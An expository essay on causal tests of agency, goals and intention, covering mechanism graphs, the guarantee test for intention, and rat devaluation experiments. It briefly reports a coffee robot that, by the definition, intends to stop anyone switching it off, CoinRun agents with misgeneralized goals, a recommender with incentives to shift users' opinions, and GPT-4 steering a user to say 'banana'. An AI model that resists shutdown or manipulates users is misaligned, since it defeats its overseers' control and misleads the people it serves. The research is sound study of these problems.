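The mouse will change its policy only if it knows the cheese has moved. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which happen before the agents choose their policies and which they can take into account, from post-policy interventions, which happen too late for them to adapt. If a researcher secretly moves the cheese after the mouse has settled on going right, the mouse still goes right and finds the cheese only 30 percent of the time.

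In a mechanized graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and a post-policy one changes an ordinary variable. Kenton and colleagues explain the difference by imagining that the mouse runs the course many times and learns only from earlier runs. Moving the cheese on every run changes a mechanism, because the mouse has time to find out, while moving it on one run after the mouse has finished learning changes only that run. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to games in which each agent knows about some of the interventions and not others.

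A pre-policy intervention changes both the world and what the agent expects, while a belief intervention changes only what the agent expects. But since the mouse acts on what it expects, the experiments that follow could use false beliefs instead of real changes, at least until the mouse learned from its failures that those beliefs were false.

### Cutting a variable off from its effects

The mouse responds to changes in both p and q, so its policy depends on how it reaches a position and on where the cheese is. To find out whether it values being in a certain position for its own sake, the researcher breaks the causal link between position and its effects.

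Let W be the variable the agent may value. The researcher changes the mechanisms of everything W directly affects, so that those variables no longer depend on W or on any of their other causes in the graph. The agent has to know about this change. The researcher then changes the mechanism of W itself, keeps all other mechanisms fixed, and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, the agent's interest in W can't come from W's effects, because W no longer has any.

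A second check tests whether the policy responds to W's mechanism because of the decision's effects. The researcher restores W's effects, cuts the decision off from its own effects and changes W's mechanism again. This time the policy should stay the same, since the agent's choice no longer affects anything. If W passes both checks, Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from W's mechanism to the agent's policy a terminal edge.

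The mouse's position fails the first check. The researcher can remove the link between position and cheese by tossing a coin after each run and giving the mouse cheese on heads, wherever it has ended up. The mouse now has a 50 percent chance of cheese in either direction, so it has no reason to respond when p changes.

The cheese passes the test. It has no effects in the graph to cut, and the mouse changes direction when q falls to 0.1. For the second check, the researcher makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slides left or right at random whatever it chooses. The mouse then has no reason to change its policy based on where the cheese is.

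Now suppose a second mouse also likes the right-hand square for its own sake, and gets an extra utility of 0.5 for ending up there. The table gives each mouse's expected utility for going right and going left.

| What the mouse knows | Wants only cheese | Also likes the right-hand square |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.70 or 0.30: goes right | 1.075 or 0.425: goes right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.30 or 0.70: goes left | 0.675 or 0.825: goes left |
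| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.30 or 0.70: goes left | 0.425 or 1.075: goes left |
| p = 0.75, cheese by coin toss | 0.50 or 0.50: no preference | 0.875 or 0.625: goes right |
| p = 0.25, cheese by coin toss | 0.50 or 0.50: no preference | 0.625 or 0.875: goes left |

The mice behave identically in the first three rows, although both p and q change. They differ only when the coin toss replaces the link between position and cheese. The second mouse still chooses its direction according to the ice so that it will probably end up on the right, which means its position has a terminal edge.

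The hotel's soundproofing was a cut of the same kind, but the only question there was whether a guest kept swimming. Kenton and colleagues also ask whether the agent adapts when the way to get the thing changes, which helps rule out habit. Suppose Alice still orders vegetables after reading the article, and then learns that the kitchen has mixed up its orders, so that anyone who asks for ice cream gets vegetables. She will ask for ice cream if she loves vegetables, but will ask for vegetables as usual if she is following a routine.

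A terminal edge shows that the agent cares about a variable, but not which value the agent prefers. A mouse that hated the right-hand square would also respond to the ice after the cut. To infer from the mouse's choices that it likes the square, we still have to assume that it is trying to get what it wants, as we did with Alice and her reversed double.

### From experiments to agents and goals

The researcher doesn't need to know in advance which variables are decisions. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that builds the graph from experiments. For each ordered pair of variables, the researcher changes the first, holds every variable outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the second responds. If it does, the procedure draws an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, so the researcher has to check 30 pairs,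 each at many settings. The procedure then applies the cutting test to every arrow between two mechanism variables.

Another procedure uses the terminal edges to find the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if one leads out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues also show how to work out, from a diagram of agents and goals, which arrows the experiments should reveal.

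They prove that the first two procedures recover the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions.

Suppose we link each decision to the utilities it affects. To tell agents apart, the procedure needs each agent's decisions and utilities to form one connected group that contains no other agent's decisions or utilities. This condition fails when a human and a robot assistant share a utility, and the procedure then merges them into a single agent. In another example, a red player's choice affects only a blue player's payoff, while the blue player's choice affects the red player's payoff. The procedure doesn't recognize the red player as an agent, even though the red player might gain by adopting a policy that changes how the blue player acts.

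The test requires each agent to play a best response, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected utility after every change to the mechanisms. A mouse that doesn't notice the cheese has moved, or can't work out how to respond, will keep going right, and the researcher will fail to identify the mouse's goal.

The agent must also be correct about what the change will do, which is a strong requirement even for an agent with a lot of experience. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients. Treatment A succeeds for 60 percent of them and treatment B for 40 percent. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held constant by a second drug. Two models of the disease fit all of its experience equally well, but under one, A will now succeed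 for 80 percent of patients and B for 20 percent, while under the other, A will succeed for 40 percent and B for 80 percent. Two AIs with the same goal and the same past behaviour could therefore respond differently to the same intervention, and a researcher might mistake a difference in their beliefs for a difference in their goals.

**Fixed tie-breaking.** An agent must always use the same order to choose among equally good policies. The first mouse has no preference once a coin toss decides who gets the cheese. If it happened to go right when p was 0.75 and left when p was 0.25, the researcher would wrongly conclude that it cared about its position. A similar arbitrary switch during the second check would make the researcher reject the cheese as a goal.

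**Only decisions adapt.** Only a decision's mechanism may have a terminal edge leading into it. If another variable's mechanism has one, the procedure will count that variable as a decision. For example, a flower's colour may have evolved to suit the bees nearby, and would have evolved differently had they preferred another colour. If the experiments covered enough generations, the procedure could label the colour a decision.

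The test requires unrestricted interventions, meaning that the researcher can make each variable depend on its direct causes in any way. If the researcher could only move q between 0.6 and 0.9, the mouse would go right every time, so the test would not reveal that the cheese is a goal.

The procedure can still detect a decision under weaker conditions. The researcher has to include the agent's goal, or a step on the way to it, among the variables, and must be able to make changes that the agent can respond to and that are large enough to alter the best policy. But without the full set of assumptions, the procedure may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

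### Thermostats and frozen policies

A system may fail the test even though the process that produced it passes. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

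The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where a program improves its policy by trial and error. Developers often freeze the policy once training ends. If a program has learned to always go right, its frozen policy will keep going right after the cheese moves to the left. If the developers retrained the program with the cheese on the left, it would learn to go left. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the learned policy in general is not.

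A frozen program that has learned to approach cheese wherever it sees it will go left when the cheese is moved to the left, without any retraining. Such a program can adapt to some changes in the consequences of its actions, as long as its inputs include information about them. This matters for belief interventions, which test how the finished program responds to new information. Retraining the program in a changed environment tests what the training process selects for, so the two experiments may give different results.

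In an online discussion of the paper *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. A co-author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex results from a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. The co-author hoped to develop an account of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

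Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism variables to examine an online content recommender, which might push people towards extreme views because their clicks then become easier to predict. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their causal graph, changing the user's opinions does not affect this reward, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to change them.

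This conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Developers commonly train the model on past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the recommendations the system learned to make. The graph of mechanisms therefore contains a path from the way content changes people's opinions to the system's policy, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. If the predictions came from a fixed formula instead, the path would disappear, although the ordinary causal graph would stay the same.

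The terminal edge in this example comes from predicted clicks, so the system doesn't value changing people's opinions for its own sake. A developer could check for the path by changing how simulated users react to content, retraining the whole system, and seeing whether its recommendations change.

### Rival measures of agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to recognize agents from behaviour, without changing the consequences of the agents' actions. They use Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of explanation. One describes a system as a device, by stating which output follows each input. The other describes it as an agent, by stating a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Each kind starts with a probability of one half. In the general version of the method, shorter descriptions within each kind start with a higher probability than longer ones.

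It is easier to predict a falling stone's motion with Newton's laws than by assuming the stone wants to reach the ground, because that assumption doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as a physical mechanism or as an agent. The neural network in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, since "it wants to win at Go" replaces an enormous list of numbers.

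Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one choice between left and right, "go right" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it. The approach also considers only what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. A random guess gives each move a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse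 that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

This score measures degrees of goal-directedness, but unlike the cut, it can't separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. They call these intermediate variables pseudo-terminal goals. On the icy floor, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 both for wanting cheese and for wanting to be on the right. A mouse that does its best to avoid the cheese also gets the same score as one that does its best to get it.

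MacDermott and colleagues argue that their measure has the advantage that it doesn't need mechanism variables. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A researcher can model essentially the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, but the paper's procedure finds an agent only in the model that has them. In the online discussion, one of the paper's co-authors answered a similar objection by pointing to repeated games, where the mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next. Roman Leventov objected there that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so the line between mechanisms and other variables isn't always clear.

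But MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not hold in new conditions. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead the system to spend its time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that happen to predict behaviour in one setting.

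### Goals depend on the variables in the graph

Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify different goals depending on which variables the researcher includes. In their example, an engineer's blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If the graph includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the goal. If the researcher leaves out the readings, it labels the thermometer the goal.

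The result also depends on how detailed the causal graph is. In actor-critic learning, one part of a program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward they will bring. The actor is trained to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. The procedure therefore finds two agents, neither of which has reward as its goal, although the program as a whole seems to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a simpler graph with one reward-seeking agent was also accurate.

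*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proves this for a program that makes a single decision. It shows how to translate interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simpler one so that both models give the same results. In the simpler model, the combined agent chooses actions to maximize reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues also treat a utility as a function of variables in the graph, not as a separate variable. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are opposites by definition, and neither causes the other. This may make it too easy to assign goals, because a utility function that rates all outcomes equally fits any behaviour and would make any variable count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes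 under some change to the other mechanisms.

Some researchers draw broader conclusions from this dependence on the model. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that particular piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other.

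These objections apply more to the interpretation of an experiment than to its result. Once a researcher has chosen the variables and the interventions, whether the mouse changes its policy doesn't depend on the observer. But the choice of variables limits what the result can mean. In the icy grid, the cheese passed the test partly because the graph included no variables for it to affect.

To find out whether the mouse wants cheese only to relieve its hunger, the researcher would have to add hunger to the graph and remove the link from cheese to hunger. One way is to feed the mouse the same full meal after every run, whether or not it finds the cheese, and let it learn to expect this. If the mouse then stops adjusting its direction when the cheese moves, it wanted the cheese only to relieve its hunger. If it still follows the cheese, it may like the taste, or the cheese may serve some other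 purpose missing from the graph.

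## Testing intention by guaranteeing the outcome

A mouse that gets a full meal after every run no longer needs to find cheese to satisfy its hunger. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses guarantees like this to define intention. By its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

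Computer scientists have no agreed definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this an open problem and notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems describes the attempt to define intention formally as "the road to hell". Ward and colleagues consider only the intention with which an agent acts, meaning its reasons for choosing one action over another. They leave aside other senses, such as intending to do something next year.

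### Side effects and multiple reasons

In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour's car. Suppose the insurance money is worth 10 to him, the lost property and risk are worth −4 to him, and he doesn't care about the car. Setting the fire is then worth 6 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0.

If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he would not set the fire. He therefore intends to collect the insurance. If a falling tree were going to crush the car anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, and he would still set the fire. He therefore doesn't intend to destroy the car, although he knows he will. This sense of intention matches what lawyers call direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also includes side effects that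 are almost certain.

An agent may have several reasons for one action. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Suppose the donation costs her 8, each benefit is worth 5 and the newsletter is worth nothing. Donating is then worth 15 − 8 = 7. If it brought her only one of the three benefits, it would be worth 5 − 8 = −3, and she would keep her money.

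| What happens even if she keeps her money | What keeping it is worth | Does she still donate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Yes |
| The charity's work gets done | 5 | Yes |
| The work gets done and her friends admire her | 10 | No |
| The same, and she gets the newsletter | 10 | No |

No single benefit passes the test, because the other two are still enough to make her donate. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass the test together. Any two of the three benefits pass together, so she intends all three.

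But the last row of the table, which includes the newsletter, also passes. To exclude side effects like this, the definition requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes. The newsletter can't belong to a minimal set, because removing it never changes what she does.

### Outcomes beyond the agent's control

The definition builds on one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which also uses minimal sets. The sets are needed there to handle the case of a man who plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one alone.

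Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first use a version of the guarantee test to find the variables the agent intends to affect. They then say that the agent intends to bring about whichever possible value of those variables it likes best. For example, a doctor removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation could be fatal. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives and prefers a cure to death, so the doctor intends a cure even if the patient dies.

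Ward and colleagues object that the best possible outcome may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, whatever the algorithm recommends. Suppose the algorithm gets a utility of 1 when the user stays awake and watches, and 3 when the user falls asleep, because the app then runs all night. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, even though it can't cause that. It doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, although that is why it chose the video.

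Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out a related difficulty. When luck plays a large part, we usually say that a person "hopes" for the best outcome rather than intends it, as when someone buys a lottery ticket.

Ward and colleagues solve the problem by applying the guarantee only in particular settings. A setting specifies how every chance event turns out. In a setting where the user stays awake, the algorithm intends the user to watch. In a setting where the user falls asleep, the app would have kept running whatever the algorithm recommended, so a guarantee there would change nothing. The definition excludes such settings by requiring the collection of settings to be minimal too.

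To state the full definition, let π be the agent's policy and π′ another policy it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if there is a set of variables Y that includes the outcome, and a collection of settings W that includes the actual one, such that:

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in the settings W to the values π would give it)

No smaller choice of Y or W may satisfy the inequality. In Bob's case, Y is the insurance payment, the left side is 6, and the right side is 10.

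Ward and colleagues call this subjective intention because the probabilities and utilities are the agent's own. They use an old philosophical example to show how beliefs matter. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

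### Inferring intention from behaviour

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's probabilities and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, behavioural intention, which tests what the agent does instead of comparing utilities, so the observer doesn't need to know the agent's goals. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when somebody guarantees that outcome in the real environment. The sets of outcomes and settings must again be minimal.

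*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition by Ward and colleagues "behavioral rather than mentalistic". That description fits behavioural intention, but subjective intention depends directly on what the agent believes and wants.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible intervention. It must also choose π over the alternative π′ only when π gives it strictly more utility.

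Bob's case shows how the proof works. Suppose he stops planning the fire once the insurer guarantees the payment, so he behaviourally intends to collect the money. The guarantee hasn't changed what the fire is worth to him, since the fire would have brought him the money anyway. Because he chooses optimally, leaving the garage alone must now be at least as good as setting the fire, which is what subjective intention requires.

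To prove the other direction, suppose that once Bob is sure of the money, leaving the garage alone is at least as good for him as setting the fire. If it is better, an optimal Bob will leave the garage alone. If setting the fire has no downside for him, the two options are equally good, and an optimal Bob might still set it. The condition about strictly higher utility rules this out, because he no longer gains anything from the fire.

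Real agents may not meet these conditions. Bob might not believe the insurer, or he might be so used to the plan that he carries it out anyway. The behavioural test would then miss his intention. The test can also give false positives, since it applies to any system that changes its behaviour in response to an intervention. Ward and colleagues say the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe the system as a rational agent.

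### What robust behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

The theorem connects an agent's subjective beliefs to an observer's model of the real environment, so it is useful only if the two roughly match. To support this assumption, Ward and colleagues cite *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

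Suppose an agent predicts whether a plant will flower and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. A researcher turns on the heating and tells the agent that the plant will grow normally with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will cut off its buds. If the agent thinks that a heated plant will flower with probability h, it expects flowers with probability q × h. It predicts flowers only when q × h is more than one half. If the researcher varies q and finds that the agent switches its prediction at q = 5/7, h must be 0.7.

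The researcher then turns the heating off. This time, if the plant doesn't grow normally, somebody will replace it with one already in bloom. If the agent switches at q = 5/8, it must think an unheated plant has a 20 percent chance of flowering, since 5/8 × 0.2 + 3/8 = 1/2. The difference between 70 and 20 percent shows that the agent believes heat helps the plant to flower.

Richens and Everitt prove that, except in rare finely balanced cases, optimal choices across all such mixtures reveal the complete causal model of everything that influences the agent's utility. The result holds approximately for agents with small regret, meaning that they lose little utility compared with the best policy. The errors in the recovered model then grow in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

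But the observer must already know the agent's utility function. An observer who thought the agent got more utility from correctly predicting flowers than from correctly predicting no flowers would infer the wrong value of h.

The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a prediction that doesn't affect the plant. It therefore doesn't apply to intention, because Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects that outcome and the outcome affects its utility.

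*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. The algorithm in a shorter paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), still requires a known utility function and doesn't recover the probabilities of the decision's direct effects. In Bob's case, it wouldn't reveal how likely he thinks his match is to set the garage on fire.

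### Means pass the test as well as ends

Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. To do this it must get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off. If somebody guaranteed the outcome of any of these steps, the robot could skip that step and still fetch the coffee. So by their definition the robot intends every step, including staying switched on, although it wants only the coffee.

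The definition of intention deliberately includes the steps an agent needs to reach a result it intends. This follows a requirement proposed by Hal Ashton, who studies legal definitions of intent for algorithms. The guarantee test therefore finds what an agent intends, but not which of those things it values for their own sake.

To separate the two, a researcher could combine the guarantee with the cut that Kenton and colleagues use to disconnect a variable from its effects. Suppose one robot values only coffee, which gives it 10 units of utility. Another gets 10 from coffee and 3 from having beans. Fetching beans reduces either robot's utility by 1, and normally there is no coffee without beans. The table gives each robot's expected utility from fetching beans and from not fetching them.

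| What the robot knows | Wants only coffee | Also likes beans |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee requires beans | 9 or 0: fetches | 12 or 0: fetches |
| Coffee requires beans, and somebody will bring them anyway | 9 or 10: doesn't fetch | 12 or 13: doesn't fetch |
| A coin toss decides whether there is coffee | 4 or 5: doesn't fetch | 7 or 5: fetches |
| A coin toss decides, and somebody will bring beans anyway | 4 or 5: doesn't fetch | 7 or 8: doesn't fetch |

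When coffee depends on beans, both robots stop fetching beans if somebody else will bring them, so both intend to have beans. When a coin toss decides whether there is coffee, only the robot that likes beans keeps fetching them. It still stops if somebody else will bring them, which shows that it wants the beans themselves and isn't just fetching them by routine. As with the mouse, the researcher could change only the robots' beliefs about these conditions, rather than the conditions themselves.

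The guarantee test can also miss one of an agent's ends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and studying itself lowers the total by 1, so studying is worth 19. If she were sure of good grades, she would get both without studying, for a total of 20. If she were sure only of the job, not studying would be worth 10 instead of 19, so she would still study. Guaranteeing both would stop her from studying, but that set isn't minimal, because guaranteeing the grades alone is enough. Their definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, although she values it as much as the grades. Ward and colleagues' definition uses minimal sets in the same way and gives the same answer.

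Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. Accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, so she intends to get the job.

In their analysis of a trolley problem, what the agent intends also depends on the choice of variables. The agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model is appropriate for someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

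### Agents trained to collect a coin

Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin.

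In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. The agent's score was almost the same as with a visible one, which suggests that it had been getting coins only by running into them. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them wherever they were.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the original agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the end even when the coin was right in front of it. The agent trained with varied coin positions stopped heading for the end when the coin was nearby, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They concede they couldn't check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so the original agent's behaviour shows only that the coin wasn't enough reason on its own for running to the end.

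Putting a coin in front of an agent also makes the coin easy to get, but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to take it. And the original agent might have failed to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. An agent that can't recognize the coin there isn't robustly optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on the difference between means and ends. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, but received a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. It had apparently learned to pursue keys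 even when they were no longer a means to anything. Alternatively, it might not have learned that it could have too many keys, since this never happened in training.

### GPT-4, the ambulance and the banana

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They gave it a prompt, then added a sentence saying that some outcome had already happened or was certain to. If the meaning of its answer changed, they took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the outcome. They did this in a few short conversations, and the experiments on language models described later are larger.

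In one conversation, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin unless the user was allergic to it. Ward and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help. But medical help is normally a means to survival, and the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 also treated it as a goal in itself.

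In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed. When the question suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 kept steering the conversation towards bananas. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but did not intend "apple".

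The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey", and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. Once the user had said "monkey", GPT-4 tried to get them to say "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" therefore passed the guarantee test too, although the instructions had made it only a means of getting them to say "banana".

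### When the added sentence changes something else

In the last conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate some harmful instructions from French into English, and it did. When Ward and colleagues added a sentence in which the user claimed to already know what the instructions explained, GPT-4 refused. If we apply the behavioural definition mechanically, GPT-4 intended to teach the user the harmful information, because it stopped helping once the user already had it.

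Ward and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that GPT-4 didn't recognize what the instructions were for until the added sentence named their purpose. On this reading, GPT-4 didn't intend to teach the user anything harmful. It was like Louis, who didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

The other explanation is that GPT-4 understood the instructions from the start, but the added sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, both of which OpenAI had trained it to do. It may have put more weight on being helpful at first, and more on avoiding harm once the user named the subject openly. If so, it may have intended in the original conversation to give the user the information.

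In both explanations, GPT-4 refused because the sentence mentioned the subject, not because the user already had the information. A researcher could check this by adding a different sentence that mentions the subject but not what the user knows. If GPT-4 still refused, its refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user.

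## Belief experiments on animals and people

Psychologists can't ask a rat why it presses a lever or tell it that its food is guaranteed, so they have to change what the rat wants, or what it has learned about the lever, and see whether it keeps pressing.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. The animal must want the outcome and believe that the action causes it. In *Actions and Habits* (2018), Dickinson and Omar Perez wrote that researchers test the desire criterion by changing the value of the outcome. An action meets the belief criterion only if the effect of that change depends on the link between the action and the outcome.

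*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) defends these tests against the objection that they ignore an animal's evolutionary history. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even behaviour that involves no beliefs looks rational there. To tell whether beliefs are involved, a researcher has to put the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold.

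Both tests fit the earlier formula for what an outcome is worth to an agent, w_M + d × w_E. Here M is pressing the lever, E is getting a food pellet, and d is how much the rat thinks a press raises its chance of a pellet. A researcher can reduce w_E by making the food worthless to the rat, or reduce d by breaking the link between the lever and the food. A rat that presses only for food should stop pressing in either case.

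### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Dickinson published the standard version of the first test, called outcome devaluation, in 1981. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the procedure. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn either sugar pellets or grain pellets, while the other kind came regardless of what they did. The researchers then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others it was the other kind.

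When the lever came back for the test, it no longer produced pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new about it. Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than rats that had come to dislike the free pellets. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one food, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. The rats must have known which pellet the lever produced.

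The procedure is meant to change a desire, but it might change a belief instead. A rat might still like sugar but have learned that illness follows it, just as Alice would give up vegetables she loved if she thought they were poisoned. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments that compared these explanations. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. If this had taught them that sugar predicts illness, they should have pressed less afterwards. But they pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again after the illness and so could discover that they now disliked it.

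Robert Rescorla then found that rats could cut back without this second taste. Balleine and colleagues suggested that the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received the injection straight after their only sugar session, and the other half six hours later, too late for them to connect it with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less than the others did, but the first action just as often.

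In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, then half of them tasted the sugar solution again while the rest tasted water. The extra taste of sugar reduced the first action but had no further effect on the final one. An early step towards food therefore seems to depend on the animal's experience of that food. A researcher who left out the second taste could wrongly conclude that the rats had not been taking that step to get sugar.

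Heyes and Dickinson give a similar warning about thirst. When rats working for a sugar solution are switched from hunger to thirst, they adjust how much they work only if they have already consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who expected thirst alone to change how much the rats wanted the solution might see them keep working at the same rate and conclude that they weren't doing it for the sugar. If behaviour doesn't change, the action may not be goal-directed, or the researcher may have changed the wrong thing.

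### Breaking the link between lever and food

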